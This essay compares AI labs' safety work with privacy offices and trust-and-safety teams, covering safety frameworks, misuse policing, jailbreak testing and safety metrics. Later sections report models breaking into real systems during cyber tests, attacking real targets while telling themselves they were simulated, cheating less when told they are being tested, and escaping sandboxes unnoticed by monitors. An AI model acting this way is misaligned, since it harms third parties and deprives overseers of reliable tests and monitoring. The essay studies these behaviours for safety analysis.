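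Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the difficulty of the problem can't fully explain the low scores. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75 percent and the median was 20. The researchers suggest that labs could borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

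The frameworks were weakest on the least familiar dangers. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk nobody had identified before. None reached 25 percent on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of AI systems was 6 percent, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

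Some promises also became weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's third version replaced the named councils that reviewed its plans with an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues point out that such changes could reflect learning, but that when a company gives no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether they do. They contrast these companies with Anthropic, which explained its February 2026 changes at length. Those changes came too late to affect Anthropic's score.

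These findings partly fit symbolic compliance, but the study can't establish it. The researchers scored what companies promised in their frameworks, without checking whether they kept those promises or whether the procedures worked. This is a serious limitation here, because Edelman's judges made much the same inference from the presence of a structure. Anthropic received 75 percent for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, and would have received the same score even if everyone ignored the officer. A company with careful engineers and a thin document would score badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and the study's criteria come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The researchers disclose both facts.

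The parallel with legal endogeneity is closer. Edelman described companies that gave a vague law its meaning after it had passed, whereas frontier labs wrote their frameworks before there was a law. Karnofsky says one aim from the start was to supply material for future regulation. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. That makes the promises more credible, but also gives company lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will". The changes at xAI came before California's governor signed that law, so lawyers' fear of these fines at most partly explains vague wording.

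There is also evidence that a framework can change what a company does. Karnofsky credits the RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the filters that block such requests largely because the policy required strong protection. Making the filters work then required cooperation from teams with other priorities, including those that ran the production systems, handled customers' complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and dealt with the outside companies that offer Anthropic's models. The policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer grounds to insist on that cooperation.

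Karnofsky worked on the policy, so he is not a neutral source, but he is frank about its drawbacks. He suspects that concentrating on a few prominent security measures led Anthropic to neglect duller ones that would have made the company safer overall, and he is unsure whether even the filters were worth the effort.

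## Policing misuse of AI products

Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons are part of a larger effort to stop customers from misusing its models. Most of that effort concerns more ordinary abuse, such as fraud, spam, propaganda and the sexual exploitation of children, which social platforms were policing long before chatbots became popular. This is therefore the part of an AI lab that trust and safety is most likely to have shaped.

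### How a platform enforces its rules

A platform's staff first define what counts as abuse, then decide how to look for it. TSPA distinguishes reactive enforcement, which starts when a user or another outsider reports something, from proactive enforcement, in which the company searches for violations itself. Small companies mostly wait for reports because they lack the engineers to build classifiers, programs that sort material into categories such as spam and not spam. Proactive enforcement works best for abuse that is severe, widely unwanted and easy to define. It is also the only way to catch some offenders, such as members of a private drug-trading group, who are unlikely to report one another.

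Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that estimates whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Meta has more than 15,000 reviewers, according to its *Detecting violations*, but software removes most violating content before anyone reports it. Meta is now giving more of the work to newer AI systems. Under the plan in its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people will still write the rules, make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account, and inform the police when the law requires it.

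Moderators can delete a post, label it or make it harder to find. They can also suspend a user, block a risky feature such as live streaming, cut off advertising income or ban the account permanently. Many large platforms count strikes, so several small violations lead to a ban. The most serious step is referral to the police, which TSPA reserves for cases such as child abuse, terrorism and imminent violence.

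Organized abuse needs different methods from everyday moderation, because a fake account's posts may look harmless until someone notices that 50 other accounts behave the same way. TSPA's *Trust & Safety Fundamentals* therefore covers investigations in a separate chapter. Another chapter covers transparency reports, in which companies publish figures on their enforcement.

### The same steps at Anthropic and OpenAI

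At Anthropic, the Safeguards department writes the Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with the company's models. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how staff consider five kinds of harm when drafting the policy: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to people's autonomy. They also ask outside experts on subjects such as terrorism and child safety to try difficult prompts. Before the 2024 US election, one such exercise examined when Claude might give voters outdated information. Anthropic responded by adding a banner that directed users to a reliable voting site, much as platforms attach labels to posts about elections or vaccines.

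Other parts of the process match platforms' practices just as closely. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, staff found that it could help spammers, so they built a way to switch it off for suspicious accounts, which a platform would call "feature blocking". Once a model is in use, classifiers check conversations for particular violations. Another system compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material, using digital fingerprints called hashes. Staff can warn users or close their accounts.

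Some of the most serious cases go to investigators. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides their work into six steps. They detect suspicious activity, investigate it, try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the company's defenses, and share what they learned with governments, other investigators or the public.

OpenAI's description of its procedure would fit almost any platform. Its *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists automated detection, user reports and human review, followed by warnings, restrictions or bans. Users can appeal by writing to an email address that begins with "trustandsafety". Some of this is literally platform moderation, because OpenAI also runs a forum, a public feed and a store for customized chatbots.

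The law explains part of the similarity. OpenAI warns users against submitting "manifestly unfounded notices", a phrase that closely follows the EU's Digital Services Act. The same page refers readers to OpenAI's arrangements for complying with British, Australian and Brazilian laws. Lawyers may well have written those passages to meet the same requirements that platforms face. But Dave Willner was running trust and safety at OpenAI before most of these rules applied, so they explain some of the current wording but not why the team exists.

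### The campaigns OpenAI exposed in October 2026

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts belonging to two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, and the operators there had used virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location.

The Russians ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented director named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. They also forged documents and audio recordings. In one recording, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about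 to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to issue a denial.

OpenAI's investigators got their best evidence from the Russian operators' internal reports. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that the Russians had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. According to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), these reports discussed wages, hiring and firing at the center, which suggested to OpenAI that the operators controlled it. The operators had also taken credit for events they did not cause, so investigators had to check their claims against what had happened. Investigators at a social network usually see a campaign's accounts and posts but seldom its internal memos.

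OpenAI did not blame a particular government agency. It noted the Russian operators' strong interest in Politology, an organization descended from the network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group. It thought the Iranian campaign looked like a commercial contractor's work but could not say which contractor.

The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. If they used ChatGPT throughout, OpenAI took more than a year to stop them. Banning them did not remove the articles. NPR reported that one outlet, Middle East Monitor, had since removed the fake authors' pages, while posts by another invented author remained in the community section of the American site Daily Kos. Unlike a platform that can delete a banned account's posts, OpenAI has to rely on publicity to persuade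 other companies to deal with material already published on their sites.

OpenAI also rated the campaigns' impact on a six-point scale. It gave the Russian one a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, while most campaigns get a 1 or 2. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published that August, identifies the measure used for an earlier case as the Brookings Breakout Scale, which tracks how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo published the scale in 2020, then led threat intelligence at Meta and later joined OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) compares cases by "actor, behavior, content", a scheme that the researcher Camille François proposed in 2019 for disinformation on social media. Both methods are so specific that a lab designing its reports from scratch would have been unlikely to arrive at the two of them.

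The campaigns were also old-fashioned. OpenAI compared the Russian center to a fake news outlet from 2020 that was linked to Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency. Facebook and Twitter had acted against that outlet. Platform investigators already knew what to look for, so the lab had good reason to hire them and keep their methods.

### A product that writes the content

When a user asks a chatbot for a lie, the company's own product writes it, whereas Facebook decides what to do with lies that its users wrote. This makes the chatbot company more directly responsible for the result, but also lets it intervene before the text exists. Anthropic can add instructions in the middle of a conversation if a classifier detects a likely request for spam or malicious software, and in a few cases it can stop Claude from answering.

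Anthropic can also build rules into the model. Safeguards staff discuss with the people who train Claude how it should behave in sensitive cases. If tests turn up harmful answers, Safeguards staff can ask for changes to the reward model, which scores answers during training. The policy writer's decision then affects how Claude responds to everyone, so a badly drawn rule could make it refuse a nurse's question about overdoses as well as a poisoner's. For conversations about self-harm, Anthropic worked with the crisis-support company ThroughLine so that Claude would learn to respond with some care instead of simply refusing.

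The rest of the system is still needed after training because a model can misjudge a request or miss that 20 individually harmless requests add up to a scam. Anthropic therefore summarizes individual interactions and examines the summaries together to find patterns across an account. Investigations of fake accounts use the same basic idea, although here a language model does much of the reading.

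People banned by an AI lab can come back, just as they can on a platform, which weakens the ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video generators. One lab's rules could have limited effect on an operation that uses several companies' models.

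### Harm from a private conversation

TSPA notes that people expect direct messages to stay private, so platforms tend to wait for the recipient to complain before searching them, with exceptions for severe abuse such as images of child exploitation. A chatbot conversation is just as private, but it has no human recipient to complain, so only the company can notice if the user is planning a crime. Labs therefore search these conversations by default, which platforms have usually avoided doing with direct messages.

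In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then five children and a teacher at a school. OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that its automated system had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company had banned the account after human reviewers examined it, but had not told the police because the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning."

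Most of the cycle had worked by the standards of platform moderation. The system flagged the account, people reviewed it and the company banned it, its heaviest ordinary penalty. But a ban is designed to protect a service and its users, and the victims were outside that group. Sam Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, an apology that the premier of British Columbia called "grossly insufficient", according to DW. It is unclear whether a report to the police eight months earlier would have prevented the attack.

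OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) described more flexible criteria for referring users to the police. The criteria allow that a user may be dangerous without having named a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioral experts help assess hard cases. A drawback of looser criteria is that the police will hear about more people who were writing fiction, venting or asking for help, and some of them may then stop confiding in a chatbot.

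Privacy practice does limit enforcement. OpenAI restricts what its reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality and data protection rules. Anthropic groups conversations into broad topics when it studies how people use Claude, so that staff can see trends without reading individual chats. Privacy can also conflict with enforcement, because data protection law favors deleting personal data once a company no longer needs it, while an investigator may want last year's conversations. In April 2026 Anthropic reported finishing an internal study of how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. A privacy office would want a say in such changes, but that doesn't mean it designed the misuse team.

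### Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic made policing misuse part of its policy on catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2024 version, a model that could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed Level 3 protections before release. The plans Anthropic published that October had four layers: vetting, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring and rapid response.

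The layers are meant to compensate for one another's weaknesses. The first classifiers have to be fast because a customer is waiting, and they reassess an answer as the model writes it. Later monitoring can be slower, and staff use what they learn from it and from outside testers to retrain the fast classifiers. Platforms also combine quick automated decisions with slower review, but they can often limit the damage from a harmful post by removing it after publication, whereas an AI company can't take back dangerous instructions once someone has read them.

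Anthropic activated these protections as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at Level 2, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. In its report on the new system, Anthropic also mentioned contractors who watch public forums and black markets for leaked passwords and signs that someone has defeated the filters.

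This changed the standing of misuse enforcement at Anthropic. Many platforms have launched products and improved their moderation later, but Anthropic now required an adequate set of filters before releasing a sufficiently capable model.

Some customers, such as vaccine scientists, need what the filters block. Anthropic exempts some users from the weapons classifiers after its staff check whether the organization is legitimate, follows company policies and keeps its information secure. It has a similar program for cybersecurity. The launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, got access to a model called Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

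Vetted access fits poorly with the platform model, in which most rules apply to every user and staff usually investigate people after they have done something wrong. The 2024 plan refers to an "enhanced due diligence process", a term best known from banks' checks on customers who might be laundering money. Other industries now also use the phrase, so it is only a hint that the idea came from banking. Suppliers of dangerous chemicals and pathogens also have to consider who is buying, and any lab that thought about the problem for long would probably have decided to vet users too.

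### Red teams and bug bounties

Computer security is probably the other main source of these safeguards. The October 2024 plan calls the four layers "defense-in-depth", security engineers' term for overlapping protections. A way around the filters is called a vulnerability, and fixing it is called "patching". Red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission, test the safeguards before criminals do. The term "red team" comes from the military, but security departments had made it routine in the technology industry well before Anthropic existed.

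Anthropic also borrows the security industry's institutions. It runs its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, through HackerOne, a company that organizes them for many software makers. Its responsible disclosure policy tells researchers how to report a security flaw privately. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government experts have looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's use of the security industry's terms, procedures and suppliers is more direct evidence of influence than a similar organization chart would be.

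Trust-and-safety staff and security engineers respond differently when a user persuades a model to give an answer that its filters should have blocked. Trust-and-safety staff see a user who broke a rule and may deserve a ban, while security engineers see a fault in the company's product and think the company should thank the user for finding it. Labs need both responses, and a bug bounty separates them by giving some people permission to attack the model. The engineers' view seems more useful for catastrophic misuse, because banning one user doesn't fix a weakness that the next user can exploit.

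Cybersecurity and trust-and-safety work had mixed long before AI labs adopted their methods. Online platforms hired security investigators to track hackers and foreign propagandists, and borrowed the phrase "threat intelligence" from them. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, had built the trust-and-safety organization at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and worked in threat intelligence at Google, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. A practice he brought to Anthropic could reasonably count as coming from either field.

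Even so, the case that AI labs inherited their practices from trust and safety is stronger here than for any other part of a lab. The people and documents that connect the two fields are better evidence than rules, warnings and bans, which alone would prove little because banks and telephone companies also cut off abusive customers. According to TSPA, Willner co-wrote the first version of the curriculum chapter on creating and enforcing policy. Nimmo's scale is a second link between the fields.

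That evidence mostly concerns everyday abuse and propaganda. It is weaker for the Level 3 safeguards. Their classifiers resemble a platform's, but the methods for testing and repairing them came from security, and the reason for building them came from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Privacy compliance mainly influenced how much of a customer's conversation staff may read and how long they may keep it.

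## What safety teams count

Privacy offices and trust-and-safety departments both have to justify their spending to people outside the department, and they do so largely with numbers. Privacy officers mostly count tasks the company has completed, while trust-and-safety managers can also estimate how much abuse users still see. AI labs now publish both kinds of figures, although neither is well suited to assessing the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

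### Tasks completed

A privacy office typically reports how many impact assessments it completed, how many requests from individuals it answered on time, what share of staff finished their training, and how many data breaches it disclosed to regulators. The law sets some of the targets. The GDPR gives a company one month to answer someone who asks for a copy of their data, with two more for complex cases. California requires businesses that handle the data of at least 10 million residents a year to publish how many requests they received, granted and denied, and how long they usually took to respond.

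These figures are an imperfect measure of how well an office protects people. If managers judge the office by its completed assessments, its staff do well by writing many short ones and get no credit for talking an engineer out of a bad idea before anyone assesses it. Training figures measure only attendance. A deadline for requests encourages speed, so an employee may send an incomplete answer on day 29 instead of a full one on day 35.

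Breach notifications are the hardest to interpret, because the number goes up both when a company's security gets worse and when its staff get better at noticing leaks. A manager who wants a low number can get one by putting little effort into finding leaks.

The counts still have some value, since a patient who asks for her medical file benefits from a prompt answer. But an office can meet all these targets while the company collects as much data as before, so symbolic compliance can go unnoticed.

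### Prevalence

Social platforms often report the share of violations they found before a user complained. Setting a target for this share encourages companies to invest in automatic detection, which is usually good for users. It also encourages them to pursue the abuse that software finds easily, and the share can rise simply because a company has made it harder to complain.

The share also leaves out anything that nobody found. In early 2021 Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, it had detected about 97 percent before any user complained. Later that year Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents with an estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of the hate speech on its site. Both figures can be true, because a company can detect nearly all of the hate speech it removes before users complain and still remove only a small part of what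 is on its site.

Platforms also report how many appeals succeed. If users win a large share, moderators are probably making many mistakes. A target for reducing that share therefore rewards careful decisions, but it equally rewards reviewers who refuse to admit an error.

Prevalence is a better measure because it includes abuse the company failed to catch. Reviewers take a random sample of views, meaning occasions on which somebody saw a post, and check how many of the posts broke the rules:

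prevalence = violating views ÷ all views sampled

If 5 views in a sample of 10,000 are of violating posts, prevalence is 0.05 percent. At that rate, a billion views would include about 500,000 views of violating posts. Guy Rosen, who ran integrity work at Facebook, responded to the reporting on Haugen's documents by saying that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 5 views in 10,000.

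Halving prevalence from 0.05 percent prevents about 250,000 exposures in every billion views. Prevalence is therefore a useful target for harms that are numerous and separate, because each exposure avoided is a gain even if others still happen. Managers can compare prevalence from quarter to quarter and move staff to wherever it is rising.

A company can still lower its reported prevalence by narrowing its definition of abuse, and an average can hide a small group of users who see a great deal of it. Prevalence estimates are also subject to sampling error. If a sample of 10,000 views contains 5 violations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.6 to 11.7 in 10,000. A platform needs a much larger sample to be sure that it has halved the rate.

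In October 2025, OpenAI published a similar measure. It estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This is a prevalence measure that counts users instead of views. OpenAI had employed people who knew prevalence from social platforms, but any company with hundreds of millions of users might have come up with it independently, so the similarity is only modest evidence that OpenAI took the measure from those platforms.

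### A thousand clean tests

Prevalence is much less useful for an event that testers hope never to see. Suppose a lab tests a model *n* times and it never fails. If the true chance of failure on each run is *p*, and the runs are independent of one another, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would still turn up 5 percent of the time:

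(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A thousand clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't establish that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the lab would need about three million clean tests.

A 0.3 percent failure rate would be excellent for a spam filter. But a popular chatbot answers far more than a million requests, and even one failure may be too many if it produces a workable recipe for a biological weapon.

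The calculation also assumes the runs are independent, which they may not be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. This one mistake put many runs at risk together, and no number of clean runs on properly isolated machines would have revealed it.

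The rate of these incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or roughly one in 47,000. It had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The rate was lower because the larger search included many transcripts from other kinds of work, not because the model had become safer.

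Averages are also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because a criminal keeps trying requests until one works. Testers can do the same and measure how much effort it takes. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time its experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. This measure is more useful for judging the risk from a determined attacker than a large number of safe answers to ordinary questions, though several hours of expert work would hardly stop a well-organized group.

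### Models that recognize a test

The 3/*n* bound applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in tests, which is increasingly doubtful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers the institute's tests of new models before release. In 96 percent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

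If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean test record gives an upper bound on its failure rate only in situations that look like tests. Even a million clean runs would only make that bound more precise, leaving the failure rate in other situations unknown.

Awareness of a possible test does not necessarily change a model's behavior, so the 96 percent figure does not measure how misleading the results are. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring that. Investigators used tools that examine a model's internal workings, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found strong signs of this in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether awareness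 made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

There is some evidence on that question, but it is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) cheated in 7 percent of runs, down from 34 percent. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on one task, and calls it very tentative.

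OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results in opposite directions. A lab therefore can't correct its scores by assuming that models always behave better when watched.

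Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity exercise at AISI in the summer of 2026, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network but had real internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's investigators recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently carried out attacks that it said would harm real people when asked directly.

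In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They advise labs not to leave such runs out of the failure rate on the grounds that the model thought nobody real was involved. This seems right, since a model that can convince itself that its victims are imaginary is dangerous whether or not it is sincere.

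One way around the problem is to study real use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that prompts written for tests can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to recognize, and propose supplementing them with real conversations. Labs also monitor their models as they work, usually by having another model read their actions and written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

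Their results also need careful reading. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the AISI research, reports that Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest simulated sandbox without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor saw only the model's actions, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45 percent also excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. Across all runs, the model escaped undetected about 16 percent of the time. The higher figure is more relevant if somebody finds a way to stop the model from refusing.

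### What the labs publish

Labs publish much more about their tests than most privacy offices publish about their assessments. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's alignment work into fixed tests for known problems, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic also report how models score on tests of dangerous capabilities.

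The biology results for Mythos 5.2 are an example of those scores. People worked with the model on demanding scientific problems for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

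Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to develop new biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. Without a number fixed beforehand, a company may see a series of modest increases and never decide that it is time to act. A number fixed too early might be arbitrary, as Anthropic found with its first thresholds, but the company could at least say what kind of result would worry it.

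Safety teams usually measure safeguards by how often a filter misses an attack and how often it blocks a harmless request. They need both figures because a filter could stop every attack by blocking every request. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a version of its classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points.

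Anthropic's safety roadmap adds public goals that the company grades itself on. Anthropic says it will try not to make goals easier just because it missed them, and it hopes that publishing them will push teams with other priorities to cooperate. In April 2026 it marked two goals as achieved: launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing the internal report on data retention. Both are real work, but a research project can launch on schedule without producing any findings.

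The published measures fall into three groups. Activity measures count work done, procedure measures record whether staff followed the rules, and risk measures relate to how likely or serious a harm is.

| What a lab might publish | Kind of measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned, research projects launched | Activity | Whether there is less harm |
| Evaluations finished on time, reports approved, breaches of policy reported | Procedure | Whether the evaluations were any good |
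| Scores against capability thresholds | Risk | Whether anyone would use the capability, and whether safeguards would stop them |
| Attacks a classifier missed, hours needed to defeat it | Risk | Whether a new kind of attack would work |
| Misbehavior in tests | Risk | Whether the model behaves the same way in use |
| Progress on a safety roadmap | Depends on the goal | Whether the goals were the right ones |

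The procedural measures, such as deadlines, approvals and reports of violations, look most like a privacy office's, but they are just as common in general corporate compliance. Capability scores more closely resemble the benchmarks that machine-learning researchers have long used to compare models, and the number of hours needed to break a safeguard is a measure security testers use. Only the count of users in distress closely resembles the measures trust and safety teams use.

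Even the measures of risk are indirect. A model may score low on a capability test because it lacks the knowledge or because it refused to answer, and OpenAI tells evaluators to check for refusals. A count of cheating may be too low because the monitor missed some cases, so AISI presents its counts as lower bounds.

Stelling and colleagues describe how a lab could connect these figures to a decision. The lab would first state how much risk it accepts, as a probability and a severity, and then pair each indicator of danger with an indicator of protection. For example, if a model's score on a weapons test reached a set level, its filters would have to meet a matching standard for resisting attack, and the lab would stop until they did. The lab would also have to justify its claim that this standard kept the remaining risk within the limit. The scores Stelling and colleagues gave showed that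 labs are still far from stating how much risk they accept.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report comes closest to an overall estimate, but it gives its main conclusions in words. It rates severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely", and says it is "somewhat likely" that existing measures would prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe. Two people can agree that something is very unlikely when one means a chance of one in 20 and the other one in a million. But numbers might only give a false impression of precision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also treats safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

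### Three days late

Procedures are easier to check than risks, and Anthropic's review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of how much such checks reveal. The company reported four lapses in October 2024. It finished evaluations three days late, and it left out some test techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. It also replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of model autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. Finally, its tests in one area were not designed to show that the model was a safe distance from the threshold, a margin the policy defined as a sixfold increase in scale.

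The late evaluation is the easiest lapse to detect, since anyone with the dates could have found it, but it is probably the least important. Anthropic said its staff used the extra days to improve the tests. If so, the evidence would have been worse had they met the deadline, even though the record would have been perfect.

The missing techniques mattered more, because a model that fails at a dangerous task on its first attempt may succeed on its tenth. A reviewer with a checklist could have confirmed that the evaluations took place and passed them without noticing that techniques were missing. Noticing that required knowing how to test a model. Anthropic, which had run the tests itself, thought it unlikely that they had seriously underestimated its models.

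The safety margin was missing because the science was too immature to support one, so Anthropic's staff could not have fully complied however careful they were. A board would learn very little from a count that treated this as one lapse, equal to a three-day delay.

Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it should track its compliance better. It then allowed more time between evaluations, which may well have improved the tests, but the same three-day delay would no longer count as a lapse. The number of lapses can therefore fall because the rule is looser as easily as because the company is more careful.

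Safety teams still have good reasons to measure procedure. A director or journalist who can't judge a biology test can understand that it was late, and the company can't easily dispute the date. For the same reason, outside reviewers can check procedure without settling how dangerous a model is. Labs also control their procedures, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure the chance of an AI catastrophe directly.

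Small lapses can also be a sign of larger ones. A team that misses a deadline may be short of people or computing power, and a company that discovers one set of badly run tests should probably look for others. In the four cybersecurity incidents, checking that the test machines were offline would have prevented the break-ins and been more useful than any failure rate for the model. That supports choosing procedures that block a known route to harm, but it is weaker evidence that minor lapses predict major ones. Testing that idea would take records from many companies over many years. Those records will be hard to collect if publishing lapses hurts a lab's reputation, because a lab that looks for its own mistakes will seem less reliable than one that doesn't, just as a company that is good at detecting leaks reports more data breaches.

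## Laws, voluntary pledges and outside reviewers

A lab that reviews its own conduct chooses what to look for and what to publish. Regulators took some of that choice away from companies that handle personal data, and privacy offices grew as a result. Governments have started to do the same with frontier AI labs, but most of their rules came after the labs had set up their safety teams.

### The order of events

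| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | The GDPR begins to apply |
| February 2022 | OpenAI appoints its first head of trust and safety |
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, make voluntary pledges to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first RSP |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework, and EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
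| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, a law on frontier AI |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
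| August 2026 | The European Commission gains the power to fine developers of general-purpose models |

The GDPR is the only one of these laws old enough to have led labs to create their first safety teams, but it has no rules on weapons or loss of control. It is more likely to affect how labs handle personal data, for example by limiting which conversations staff may read.

Companies sometimes prepare for a law before it passes, so the drafts matter too. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but that version dealt mostly with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and put no specific duties on developers of general-purpose models. The European Parliament added such duties in June 2023. Negotiators added stricter rules for models with "systemic risk" in the final talks that December, three months after Anthropic published the RSP. Anthropic knew that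 rules were coming, and Holden Karnofsky hoped regulators would adopt practices labs had tried out. But no law yet had capability thresholds for the company to copy.

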